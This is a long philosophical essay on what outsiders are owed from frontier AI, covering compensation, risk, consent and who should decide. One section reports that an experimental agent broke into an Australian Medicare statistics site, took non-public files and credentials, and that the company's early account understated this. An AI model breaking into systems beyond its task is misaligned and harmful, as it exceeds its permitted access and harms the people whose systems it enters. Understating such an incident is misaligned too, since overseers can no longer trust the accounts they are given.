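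The labeller in Nairobi therefore has a good claim to back pay if her terms were like these. If she was free to bargain and received a decent wage, she has no further claim as a worker, however profitable the model is, just as an electrician who wires a shop for a fair price doesn't get a share of its profits.

### Minerals, energy and public research

Developers usually buy their processors and electricity at market prices, and part of the money reaches mining companies, miners and governments. Miners can have the same complaint about wages as labellers. If a ruler kept the money from a country's minerals, the buyers paid someone who arguably had no right to sell them. The farmer may have a claim to part of what her country's minerals were worth, but the claim would be against everyone who bought them, including makers of cars and phones, so AI companies would owe only a small part. With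 energy, the people most likely to contribute without being paid are households whose bills rise because a data centre has moved onto their grid.

Taxpayers funded public research, and companies repay some of that money through taxes, mainly to the states where they operate. Any remaining debt is largely to the people who funded the research, such as the American voter, so this input gives statists some support. But taxpayers in poorer countries contribute too. When Bangladesh pays for an engineer's education and she then takes a job in California, the clerk's taxes have helped an American company that paid nothing towards the engineer's degree.

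Companies owe most of these debts, so the debts affect Decision C, how to spend the tax revenue, only indirectly. If a company kept money it owed the labeller, and Congress then taxed that money, part of the revenue is arguably hers. Statists can accept this, since paying a debt does not require equal shares. On Decision B, whether to restrict foreign access, the clerk can object that officials are barring her from something she and millions of other foreigners helped to make. Paying her for her contribution might settle that debt without restoring her access. On Decision A, whether to train a more capable model, an author may have a right to keep her work out of the next model, but she can't stop the company from training it on other people's work.

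### People with no traceable contribution

The farmer may never have written anything online, labelled an image or worked in a mine. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh recognise the same difficulty with fishers, young children and people on remote islands, and they discuss two ways of including everyone.

One claim rests on common ownership of the earth. In *Agrarian Justice*, Paine argued in the 1790s that the uncultivated earth was "the common property of the human race", and that private landholding had deprived most people of their inheritance without compensation. He proposed a fund that would pay everyone, rich or poor, £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50, as a right. Most of the money would come from a tenth of each estate when its owner died, because he judged that natural resources accounted for about that much of its value.

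Paine planned a separate fund for each nation, although his principle covers all humanity. Hillel Steiner's version is a Global Fund, which *Global Taxes on Natural Resources* (Casal, 2011) describes as taxing the full rental value of natural resources and dividing the proceeds equally. *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources* (Steiner, 2009) concludes that everyone is entitled to an unconditional grant of capital. A similar proposal in *Left-Libertarianism and Global Justice* would make countries pay for the unimproved resources they hold. Congo would then owe money for its minerals, and the farmer would receive a share of what every country paid. Thomas Pogge would tax the use of resources instead, which would move more of the cost to companies and their customers.

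Risse defends a much weaker kind of common ownership. It gives each person a right to use the earth's original resources to meet her basic needs, but no right to an equal share of their value. Abizadeh (2013), in *A Critique of the “Common Ownership of the Earth” Thesis*, objects that this is not ownership, since it includes no right to collect rent. He sees Risse's right as a limit on any just system of property. If he is right, it gives the farmer little beyond what human rights already gave her.

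Even Steiner's version covers only what nature supplied, such as land and ore. People made the algorithms and text, so the argument that something belongs to everyone because nobody made it does not apply to them. In the Vatican's *Magnifica humanitas* (2026), Pope Leo XIV still includes patents, algorithms and data among the goods meant for everyone, because he holds that property of every kind should serve the common good. That principle would cover far more of AI's value, but it is also much more controversial than Paine's premise.

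Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's other answer is that nobody can measure contributions well enough to separate those who helped from those who didn't, so it makes sense to benefit everyone. This is a reasonable policy if missing a contributor is worse than paying someone who contributed nothing. But it doesn't show that the farmer contributed, and uncertainty about the size of contributions is no reason to think they are equal. Her share would also depend on records staying poor. Jia and colleagues want developers to track where data comes from, and if developers managed to do so, companies would have less reason to pay people whose contributions they couldn't find.

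### Dividing a fixed sum

Suppose a company has $1,200 to divide among the four people. The voter wrote 25 blog posts that entered the training data, and the clerk wrote five. Kandpal and Raffel's method values a 2,000-word post at about $4, so the company owes them $100 and $20. The labeller worked 100 eight-hour days. At the same rate of $3.85 an hour, her work was worth $3,080, but she received only $8 a day, so the company owes her another $2,280. The farmer contributed nothing traceable. The debts total $2,400, so the company can pay half of each.

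| | By unpaid contribution | Equally | A tenth equally, the rest by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voter, United States** | $50 | $300 | $75 |
| **Data labeller, Nairobi** | $1,140 | $300 | $1,056 |
| **Clerk, Dhaka** | $10 | $300 | $39 |
| **Farmer, eastern Congo** | $0 | $300 | $30 |

The last column uses Paine's estimate that a tenth of property's value comes from nature. If that were true of AI, common ownership would give the farmer $30.

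The amounts for the other three depend heavily on how the company values their work. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* cost about 400 times as much to produce as Kandpal and Raffel's method predicts. If the blog posts were also worth 400 times the estimate, dividing by contribution would give the voter about $955, the clerk $191 and the labeller $54. If the labeller had instead received $3.85 an hour from the start, the company would owe her nothing more. These results support Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's doubts about measurement, because changing one assumption can reverse the contributors' ranking.

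If a share requires a contribution, the farmer gets nothing, however these valuations change. She gets $300 if everyone has an equal claim. Fair reciprocity supports the labeller's claim to more than she was paid, but it can't justify giving the farmer $300 unless the farmer contributed something that the company failed to trace.

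## Claims from being exposed to risk without agreeing to it

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental agent to research how much the Australian government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get data from one health agency, it broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took non-public files. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by August 12. The company told nobody in Australia until September 10, when it emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for public tip-offs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) takes these dates from documents tabled in parliament, and adds that the prime minister's office heard of the breach nine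 days after the email.

Little harm followed. The website holds only aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. In its email, OpenAI also said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but by late September it was saying that the agent had accessed some, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports.

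Both judgments can be right. Australians could insist that OpenAI keep its agents out of their government's computers, warn them promptly when it failed to, and repair any damage. They did not have to show that they had helped to build the agent, and they would have had the same claim even if it had found nothing worth taking. OpenAI accepted much of this claim in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), where it apologised for the access and for its handling of the response, and offered technical support and a task force on AI-related cybersecurity.

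The moral claim is clearer than the legal one. *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News, says it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. The government now plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report such incidents quickly.

### From harm to risk

Statists can accept this kind of claim, because physical safety is part of the minimum that Rawls and Nagel guarantee everyone, and Nozick's rights against force bind everyone. It is wrong to poison a well in Congo, just as it is in Ohio, even if the villagers there don't trade with Americans. Protection is therefore the least controversial thing an outsider can claim from a host state or its companies.

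Extending the claim to Decision A, whether to train a more capable model, requires further argument, because the company exposes people only to a chance of harm. If only actual harm counted as a wrong, a reckless company that got lucky would have done nothing wrong, and nobody could object until the harm had happened. But if imposing any risk counted as a wrong, even flying an aircraft over a house would wrong the people inside.

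The people who create a risk may also misjudge it. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb on Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. The fallout caused deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation, as Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?*. People living with a risk have reason to ask who estimated it and whether anyone outside the project could check the estimate.

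The same model can also be more dangerous in one place than in another. A cyberattack that technicians in an Ohio hospital repair in a day might close a Congolese hospital for weeks, and an engineered disease would spread faster where clinics are few. A developer that judges a model safe enough given American defences has not yet justified releasing it to the farmer in eastern Congo. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, found that work on governing catastrophic AI risk had concentrated on the United States, China and Europe. They argue that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could influence the outcome, not that their people are entitled to. But the narrow focus they criticise also leaves out most of the people at risk.

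### Asking permission

A surgeon needs a patient's consent even for an operation that would almost certainly help the patient. If the same rule covers frontier AI, a company may expose people to a serious risk only with their consent.

Requiring consent from everyone exposed to a risk respects people's authority over their own lives, but it gives each of 8.2 billion people a veto. Young children cannot consent, and a man dying of a disease that a better model might help cure could object that one stranger's refusal had doomed him. Limiting the rule to grave risks would allow ordinary activities like driving, but it would not remove the veto over frontier AI, since a chance that everyone dies is clearly a grave risk.

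The clerk in Dhaka would face the same risk if she stopped using AI at work, so her use of it doesn't show that she accepts the risk. A treaty signed by her government on her behalf would be a better substitute for her own consent, though a weak one in countries whose people cannot vote their government out.

Consent also requires some idea of what one is consenting to. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries. According to Futurism, about half of adults in Japan, Germany and France had heard "a lot" about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Those who hadn't heard a lot may still have heard something, but few of the labeller's neighbours in Nairobi could have given informed consent to a risk from superintelligence.

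### Which public has to agree

A more practical proposal requires broad public support instead of everyone's consent. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (October 22, 2025) reported on the Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. Its signatories want governments to prohibit superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories.

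The Statement does not specify which public it means. The institute released a poll with it, in which 64% of respondents thought that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) reports that Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that AI developers had not asked "humanity" whether their work was acceptable and that the institute had. But according to Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), all 2,000 respondents were adults in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population.

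Whether the ban is lifted could depend on which public is polled. Suppose that 70% of Americans come to support building superintelligence but only 40% of everyone else does. If only Americans were polled, the ban would be lifted against the wishes of most people alive. If the percentages were reversed, Americans could keep a ban that most people wanted to end.

Surveys with wider coverage measure other things. In 2026 the research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third named AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, according to GZERO Media (2026). Those respondents may still want the technology. Neither this survey nor Pew's covered Bangladesh or Congo.

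Even a worldwide majority could not consent for the minority. Strong support is better understood as evidence that a policy is reasonable. Whether everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is a separate question about democracy. The Statement's safety condition would protect the farmer even if no one ever polled her.

### Paying people for the risk

Another approach lets developers take the risk but makes them give something back. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, which they revised in 2018, imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. They argue as follows:

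1. Creating superintelligence would carry some risk of killing everyone.
2. The girl would bear her part of this risk although she has no role in the project and never agreed to it.
3. Fairness requires that people who bear a venture's risks receive a commensurate part of its benefits if it succeeds.
4. Everyone alive during the transition to superintelligence should therefore receive compensation or a share of the benefits.

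The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his co-authors say the conclusion holds for anyone who gives fairness some weight. They try to show how superintelligence should change people's existing views, whatever those are. They also suggest a wider *Risk Compensation Principle*, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for being exposed to a risk of harm, especially where nobody could pay them after the harm occurred.

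The argument doesn't depend on a shared government, trade or a contribution to the training data, so it covers the farmer as fully as the voter. Unlike a claim to basic necessities, her claim from risk does not end when she has enough. But it shrinks as the technology becomes safer, and a model that put nobody in danger would create no such claim. This gives developers a useful incentive to take more care, because doing so reduces what they owe. Bostrom and colleagues warn against charging innovators for the dangers they create without crediting them for the benefits they spread, since that could discourage valuable work.

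Some reasons for sharing AI's benefits don't depend on exposure to risk. Nobody knows who will build superintelligence first, and most people would rather have a secure share than a small chance of enormous wealth, so an insurance-like arrangement would suit nearly everyone. Sharing could also become very cheap. If the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of its output could give every person $40,000 a year.

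The size of a fair payment for risk is harder to settle. The following figures are illustrative and are not a forecast. Suppose that 8.2 billion people are alive, about 340 million of them in the United States, and that training a model carries a 1% chance that everyone dies. The expected number of deaths is 82 million, about 79 million of them outside the United States. (This is an average over the possible outcomes, since in fact either everyone dies or nobody does.)

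Suppose also that the farmer values her life at $200,000, in the economist's sense that she would accept small risks of death at that rate, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance for $200. A 1% chance of death then costs her $2,000. She has a 99% chance of surviving to enjoy a later gain, so the gain must be $2,000 divided by 0.99, or about $2,020, for her to break even.

If the voter values her life at $10 million, the same calculation gives her about $101,000. Paying every American that sum and everyone else $2,020 would cost about $50 trillion, of which Americans would get more than two-thirds. Many outsiders are much richer than the farmer, so the example exaggerates the gap. But the calculation still favors richer people, because economists infer these valuations from what people pay for safety or demand for dangerous work, and both depend on income. A poor miner may take a deadly job for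 slightly better pay because her children need food, even though she values her life as much as the voter does hers.

A policymaker who relied on such valuations would also conclude that endangering poor people costs the least. This makes no difference if a disaster would kill everyone, but it matters when a company decides where to test an agent that might damage hospitals or power grids.

Nobody has given the farmer the choice to accept or refuse $2,020, and her low price partly reflects a poverty that may itself be unjust. If she could refuse, a defender of the valuations would have a good argument that she might gladly accept, and that insisting on $101,000 could lose her a deal she wants. Policymakers can avoid the bias by giving every life the same value, or by counting deaths without converting them into money.

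Compensation has a worse problem if no one survives. After an ordinary accident, a court can make a company pay the victims or their families. After extinction there would be no company, court or victims left, so the threat of damages would do least to encourage the care needed to prevent the worst harm. Paying people for the risk, as Bostrom and colleagues propose, is an improvement, but money paid after a successful launch gives people nothing if the launch kills them, and money paid a month beforehand would be of little use to them.

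Payment doesn't replace permission either. Suppose a man points a revolver with 100 chambers and one bullet at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and he leaves $2,020 on the bedside table. He has wronged the stranger even if the stranger would have valued the risk at exactly that amount.

### Each person's own chances of gain and loss

Cars kill pedestrians who never agreed to the risk, yet most people accept driving. Nearly everyone gains something from it, including pedestrians, who may one day need an ambulance. This suggests that a risky policy is permissible if each person could reasonably accept it after comparing her own chances of gain and loss with her chances under the alternatives. Under this test, nobody has an arbitrary veto, and decision-makers can't justify a risk to the farmer by pointing to enormous benefits for other people.

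Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a similar comparison for the whole world's population. He argues that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like playing Russian roulette, because 170,000 people already die every day and superintelligence might cure disease and ageing.

His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a probability *x* of killing everyone, gives a higher life expectancy than never launching it if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

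More elaborate versions allow for safety improving during the delay, and for people who care less about the distant future or who value an extra decade more when they have few left. In many of these versions the best delay is between a few months and a few years, though very high risks can justify a longer wait or no launch at all. An early launch tends to be better if safety research is rapid, because a long wait is unnecessary, or very slow, because waiting barely helps. Bostrom often finds it best to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly, because researchers learn most about safety once they can test the real system.

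Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent". Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself imply any policy. The analysis leaves out future generations. In an online discussion of the paper, a reply defending it described its focus on existing people as one possible part of a more plausible view.

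The surgery analogy also leaves out consent. A patient can refuse an operation without preventing anyone else from having one, but either everyone is exposed to the risks of superintelligence or nobody is.

Bostrom also assumes that everyone would get the new medicine, and sets aside the possibility that citizens of the leading country would benefit more. This assumption matters especially to outsiders. His formula can be extended to someone who might not get the medicine and would have 40 years left to live without it. The table shows the highest risk of extinction at which a launch would still raise her life expectancy.

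| Her chance of getting the medicine if the launch succeeds | Medicine gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years | Medicine gives a life expectancy of 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| **Certain** | 97% | 33% |
| **1 in 10** | 77% | 5% |
| **1 in 100** | 25% | 0.5% |
| **None** | 0% | 0% |

Suppose again that the risk is 1%, and that the medicine would add 20 years of life. The launch raises the voter's life expectancy if she is sure to get the medicine, but lowers the farmer's if she has only a 1 in 100 chance of getting it. A binding promise of access might therefore do more than $2,020 to justify Decision A to the farmer. The column for 1,400 years deserves less trust, because a very long life makes even a remote chance look attractive. The farmer could reasonably refuse to risk her remaining 40 years for a 1 in 100 chance of living for centuries.

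Good odds for each person beforehand may not be enough to justify a risk. Suppose that releasing a model will almost certainly enable an attack that poisons one small town, though nobody knows which. Each person's own risk is tiny, and everyone might gain on average, but the people of the poisoned town could say that the company knew it was sacrificing somebody. Defenders of the test can reply that building any long tunnel or motorway is also likely to kill someone. That reply is fair if the builders have taken every reasonable precaution, but a company in a hurry may not have.

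### Reasons to slow down and reasons to hurry

At 170,000 deaths a day, 82 million people die in about 16 months. Suppose a pause of that length would remove the 1% risk completely, and that superintelligence would otherwise have ended all death at once. The pause would then lead to as many deaths as it prevented in expectation. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the pause could last about 13 years before it led to that many deaths. Counting years of life would change these results, since a catastrophe would kill children as well as the old, and survivors of a successful launch might live much longer.

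Many people also think that killing is worse than failing to save. An ambulance driver, for example, must not run over a pedestrian to get a patient to hospital in time. On this view, outsiders have a stronger claim against a dangerous launch than to the medicines it might produce. But a government that bans development goes beyond failing to help and stops others from helping, so it also owes a justification to the people whom development would have saved.

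Outsiders therefore have reasons on both sides of Decision A. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should, other things equal, prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. Poor countries have younger populations, but he finds that this does not outweigh their shorter life expectancy. The farmer may have a sick mother who cannot wait ten years. But the farmer also has reasons to prefer going slowly, because her area has weak defences against a disaster and she has no assurance that any new medicine would reach her village. The clerk might want time to find other work before a better model replaces her, unless she has a cancer that the model could help to cure.

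A comfortable American voter can wait more easily than the farmer's mother, who may die because of a pause that suits the voter. Launching when it suits investors may endanger all of them. But a pause does not always reduce the danger, because development could move to less scrupulous companies or into secret military programmes, two of the possibilities that Bostrom lists.

For Decision B, whether to restrict foreign access, protecting people can also be a reason for or against restriction. Keeping a model away from attackers protects computers in Dhaka as well as in Ohio. But if the model is good at finding software flaws, barring foreign hospitals from using it leaves them easier to attack.

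Under Decision C, outsiders can cite their claim to protection to ask for a share of the tax revenue based on the danger they face, not the size of the budget. Congress could spend this money on disease monitoring in eastern Congo or on securing hospital computers in Bangladesh. Unlike a payment after a catastrophe, this spending would help people while they are still alive and make the catastrophe less likely to kill them.

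## Who is entitled to take part in the decision

Congress could pay for disease monitoring in eastern Congo without asking a farmer there what she thinks. If she has a claim to a voice, she can also insist on taking part in decisions about frontier AI that put her at risk. In democratic theory, the *boundary problem* is the question of who belongs to the group entitled to decide.

The political theorist Frederick Whelan, who gave the problem this name in 1983, pointed out that a vote cannot solve it. Before people can vote on who may vote, someone has to choose the voters for that ballot. Putting that choice to a vote requires an earlier set of voters, and so on without end. If Americans voted to keep foreigners out of decisions about frontier AI and a worldwide ballot went the other way, each result would have a majority behind it, but neither vote could establish which group was the right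 one to ask.

The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that every people should define itself. Stehr (2022) objects in *The Boundary Problem in Workplace Democracy* that nobody could then call an electorate undemocratic for excluding women or a racial minority. Judging an electorate requires some principle that doesn't come from a vote.

### Everyone whom a decision affects

Under the *all-affected principle*, everyone whose interests a decision affects should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to the Roman law code of Justinian, which required everyone's approval for anything that affected everyone alike. The American political scientist Robert Dahl called it very likely the best general principle of inclusion available, but he also worried about it. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that people in the friend's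 country should vote in American elections because the results affected their country so profoundly.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin rejects the most natural reading, that people get a vote if the decision *actually* affects them, because nobody can know whom a decision will affect until someone has made it. Suppose Congress votes on whether to bar foreigners from a model they already use. The law would affect the clerk in Dhaka only if it passed, so her right to vote on it would depend on the result.

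Goodin therefore prefers to include everyone whom a decision could *possibly* affect, and argues that this means nearly everyone in the world:

1. Since nobody can wait for the outcome, everyone whom any option on the ballot could affect should have a vote.
2. The options on the ballot depend on who sets the agenda, and setting the agenda is also a decision.
3. A powerful body could put almost anything on its agenda. Congress could, for example, propose to tax AI companies and spend the money in Congo.
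4. The decisions that such a body might make could therefore affect nearly everyone.
5. Nearly everyone should therefore have a vote, at least through representatives, on what it does.

The argument works best for bodies with wide powers. A village council that may only repair local roads can do little to the farmer, whatever it puts on its agenda. Goodin suggests that states could avoid enfranchising the world by giving up their power over outsiders, though no host state is likely to give up that much power. Alternatively, he suggests, states could compensate the outsiders they affect.

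A more modest version includes only people whom a decision affects *significantly*, for example in their health, livelihood or basic rights. This avoids a worldwide vote on every trivial matter. But someone has to set the threshold, and that choice also affects people.

Whichever version is right, being affected by a decision often seems to give a person no say in it. In Robert Nozick's example, a rejected suitor may be heartbroken, but he has no vote on whom the woman he loves marries. Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* (2024) adds the case of job applicants, who have more at stake in an appointment than anyone on the panel. Defenders of the principle reply that it applies only where individual rights do not already settle who decides. This answers the suitor example, but it means the principle cannot be applied to frontier AI without a theory of rights. The farmer is in the suitor's position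 if a company has a right to train whatever it likes on its own computers, but not if the company has no right to endanger her.

Critics similarly argue that members of an association should run it themselves, because outsiders with votes could change what it stands for. Hayward (2024), in *Cities, Structural Power, and the All-Affected Principle*, suspects that people sometimes defend boundaries this way only because they are used to them. In 1974 the US Supreme Court rejected a plan to desegregate Detroit's schools by including the suburbs. The Chief Justice worried that the residents of one school district would end up electing the board that ran another district's schools. Yet hardly anyone's identity depends on a school district, and Michigan could have moved the decisions to a larger unit. National borders matter much more to people, but freedom of association mainly protects a group's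 own affairs, and a model that could disable hospitals abroad concerns people other than its developer.

Another way to protect outsiders is to limit what a group may do to them. In *Defining the demos*, Saunders would forbid a group to injure outsiders, just as the law forbids individuals to injure their neighbours. He would give outsiders a vote only where the group cannot avoid injuring them. For most decisions this is much simpler than a global election. Decision A, whether to train a more capable model, may fall under his exception. If training the model unavoidably puts outsiders in danger, the company must either stop or give them a say.

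### Everyone who has to obey

The *all-subjected principle* looks less demanding. It gives a say to everyone whom a decision binds or coerces. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, nevertheless uses a principle of this kind to argue that states may not control their borders alone:

1. Coercion subjects a person to someone else's will, so whoever coerces her must justify it to her.
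2. For a democrat, it is not enough that she could accept the justification. She must have a real opportunity to take part in the decision as a free and equal person.
3. A state's border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens.
4. Foreigners must therefore have a part in deciding on those controls.

Michael Blake uses the same premise about coercion to argue that only fellow citizens can claim equal shares. But Blake asks only for a justification that people could accept, whereas Abizadeh requires their participation. The premise that seemed to rule out the clerk's claim on the American budget may therefore support her claim to a say in decisions about the American border.

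David Miller replies that stopping someone from doing one particular thing is not the same as coercing her. A foreigner turned back at the border can still do anything else she likes, so in Miller's view the state does not owe her a say in the decision. The June order barred the clerk from two new models but left her free to use older ones, so Miller could call it prevention rather than coercion. His distinction would be less convincing if an order covered every model good enough for her work.

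Other critics object that the principle includes too many people. Valentini notes that the American law against theft is addressed to everyone, because anyone who steals on American territory faces punishment. In that sense the Congolese farmer is subject to American law, although she will probably never go to the United States. Coercion does not always entitle people to a vote either. A householder may call the police to keep an intruder out without consulting the intruder. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) look for the best account of being subject to a law and conclude that even this account has serious difficulties. They suggest treating the all-subjected principle as one part of the all-affected principle.

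A worse problem for frontier AI is that the all-subjected principle leaves out people who are in danger. Companies have a great deal of power over people they never command. Stehr cites German carmakers that lobbied against European emission rules and banks whose conduct led to the global financial crisis. A company that trains a dangerous model also doesn't order the farmer to do anything. The principle might therefore give her no say in a decision that could kill her, even while giving her a vote on American theft law.

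Power can also work without any single decision. Hayward describes how, from the 1930s, a US housing agency marked down the value of homes near what it called "incompatible racial and social groups". White buyers who wanted government-backed mortgages had to buy in white areas, and many moved to the new suburbs. Segregation grew out of many such rules and private choices, and a vote on any one of them would have changed little. The farmer's lack of internet access probably also results from many separate decisions about cables, roads and prices. Hayward would therefore give people an adequate and equal capacity to shape the relations of power they live under, though she accepts that this is harder to achieve than a vote.

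### People who share a political community

Miller and the American political theorist Sarah Song approach the problem by asking what makes democracy work:

1. Democracy requires citizens to treat one another as equals and to listen to one another, instead of each voting only for her own interests.
2. They will do this, and accept defeats and sacrifices, only if they have some solidarity with one another.
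3. Solidarity depends on things like a shared history, culture or set of values.
4. Fellow citizens of a state are more likely to share these than people scattered around the world.
5. The state is therefore usually the right electorate.

Miller's contribution to Bowman's *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (2022) also treats who belongs to the deciding body and what that body may decide as separate questions. The distinction is useful here because Americans could be the right people to make decisions about their own schools and still have no right to decide alone on a risk to everyone.

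The argument from solidarity explains why a single worldwide electorate might work badly. Eight billion people who don't trust one another could easily form permanent majorities that ignore everyone else. But Valentini objects that this concerns the conditions in which democracy functions, not who is entitled to a say. Voting together can also create solidarity. Goodin, in his chapter of Bowman's collection, recalls that middle-class men in Britain lost interest in reform once they had gained the vote in 1832. Whatever solidarity they felt with one another did not make it fair to exclude workers.

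Goodin thinks it once made sense to define electorates by territory, because people mostly dealt with others who lived nearby, so distance roughly indicated who affected whom. Distance is a poor guide to whom frontier AI affects, since the clerk may depend more on a company in San Francisco than many people in Ohio do.

The Austrian political theorist Rainer Bauböck proposes that different principles support different rights. People whom a decision affects can insist that decision-makers hear them and take their interests into account. People who live under a government's coercion can demand equal protection of the law and a way to contest it. Full citizenship, including the vote, belongs to people who have a lasting stake in a political community because their freedom and welfare depend on how well it governs itself.

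On this view, the farmer could demand a hearing on Decision A, the clerk might be able to contest the June order, and the American voter would keep her vote on the budget. This division seems sensible, but a hearing is a weak right for someone whose life is at stake. Bauböck's proposal gives the farmer less influence over Decision A than the voter, although either could die as a result of that decision.

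Valentini doubts that any general principle can settle who should decide. As an Italian living in Britain in 2016, she thought the American presidential election could affect her more than the Brexit referendum. Yet being unable to vote on Brexit seemed to her the greater wrong. One reason was that Britain could easily have included long-term European residents, while a worldwide vote for the American president would be impracticable. The other was that Britain seemed to be changing the terms on which those residents had moved there.

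The clerk could make a similar complaint if an American company encouraged her employer to rebuild its work around a model and the US government then withdrew the model, but the farmer could not, since nobody has promised her anything. Including the farmer is difficult, but like the prisoner in a town without a court, she may have a claim before anyone has found a practical way to meet it.

### Influence in proportion to stakes

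Equal votes can be unfair when people have very different amounts at stake. Three residents of a street might vote on a plan that would save two of them a little money and make the third's house uninhabitable. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to her stake in it, meaning how much the decision could affect her life, not how strongly she feels about it. On this view, equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as they often are among citizens in a general election, and someone with no stake should have no formal power.

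If each of 340 million Americans has three times as much at stake in a decision as each of the world's other 7.86 billion people, the Americans have a combined weight of 3 × 340 million, or 1.02 billion. Everyone else has a combined weight of 7.86 billion, so the Americans have 1.02 ÷ 8.88, or about 11.5%, of the total.

| Rule | Americans' share of the votes |
|---|---|
| One vote for each person in the world | 4.1% |
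| Votes in proportion to stakes, if each American has three times as much at stake | 11.5% |
| Votes only for people subject to American law, counting only Americans as subject to it | 100% |

Each American would need about 23 times as much at stake as each outsider for Americans to hold half the votes. The choice of principle therefore matters far more than any plausible adjustment to the weights.

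Brighouse and Fleurbaey also prove that if everyone votes for her own interests, and each vote is weighted by how much that person stands to gain or lose, the option with the greatest total benefit wins. In the street, two residents who gain 1 each cannot outvote a neighbour who loses 5. This weighting also prevents cycles, in which a majority prefers the first option to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, because each option has a fixed total benefit.

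The total can give priority to people who are badly off. Suppose stakes depend on the square root of a person's welfare. A policy that raises the farmer's welfare from 4 to 9 and lowers the voter's from 100 to 81 changes each square root by 1. Their votes then have equal weight, although the farmer gains only 5 units and the voter loses 19. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby (2020) also want votes to reflect how much a decision affects each person, but they reject this priority for the worse-off.

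Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer the objection that officials who could measure stakes this well might not need a vote. They say that people often know roughly how much someone has at stake without knowing which option is better for her. This is true of Decision A, which could give the labeller in Nairobi more work or replace her. Their answer supports rough weights better than exact ones, because anyone who could calculate exactly how much she would gain or lose would usually also know whether it was a gain or a loss.

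The weights also have to change with the options. Suppose a government is choosing between selling a model to everyone, selling it abroad only to a list of trusted partners, and not selling it abroad. The clerk's employer isn't on the list. She has a large stake in the choice between the first and second options but none in the choice between the second and third, because she loses the model under both.

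Expertise does not entitle anyone to extra votes. In the 19th century, John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated people more votes, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that technical knowledge gives nobody a right to speak for other people's interests. An AI researcher who understands the danger of a new model should influence Decision A by persuading the other voters.

Some philosophers think unequal votes are wrong in themselves. Niko Kolodny holds that a procedure that gives anyone a say should give everyone an equal say, since otherwise some people stand above others. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* replies that people can still relate as equals when different weights reflect different stakes. *Having enough of a say* (2025) discusses the view that political inequality is objectionable when some people have too little say, rather than whenever they have less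 than others. On that view, the farmer's complaint is that she has no say over Decision A, and meeting it would not require giving her as much influence as the voter.

Weighting votes by stake is also difficult in practice because someone has to set the weights. Host governments would have a strong incentive to exaggerate their own citizens' stakes, and whoever chose the method of measurement could often determine the outcome. Equal votes avoid this problem because nobody has to measure stakes. The proportionality principle is therefore more useful for showing that someone has far too little influence than for calculating how many votes she should have.

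### Votes inside AI companies

Companies make Decision A, so a claim to take part in it is a claim to a say in how a company uses its own staff and computers. In 2023, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued against "democratizing AI" in the sense of involving more people directly in more decisions about it. He thinks this largely duplicates existing forms of government, uses up resources in ways that can create new injustices, and leads participants to overlook moral problems. He would rather make the officials who already govern AI more democratic. He also raises the boundary problem, since companies can sell AI anywhere and the society that lives with it is the whole world.

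The claim about duplication is persuasive for the American voter, whose elected government can regulate OpenAI, but much less so for the Congolese farmer. Her government has no comparable power over the company, and making American regulators more democratic would not by itself make them accountable to her.

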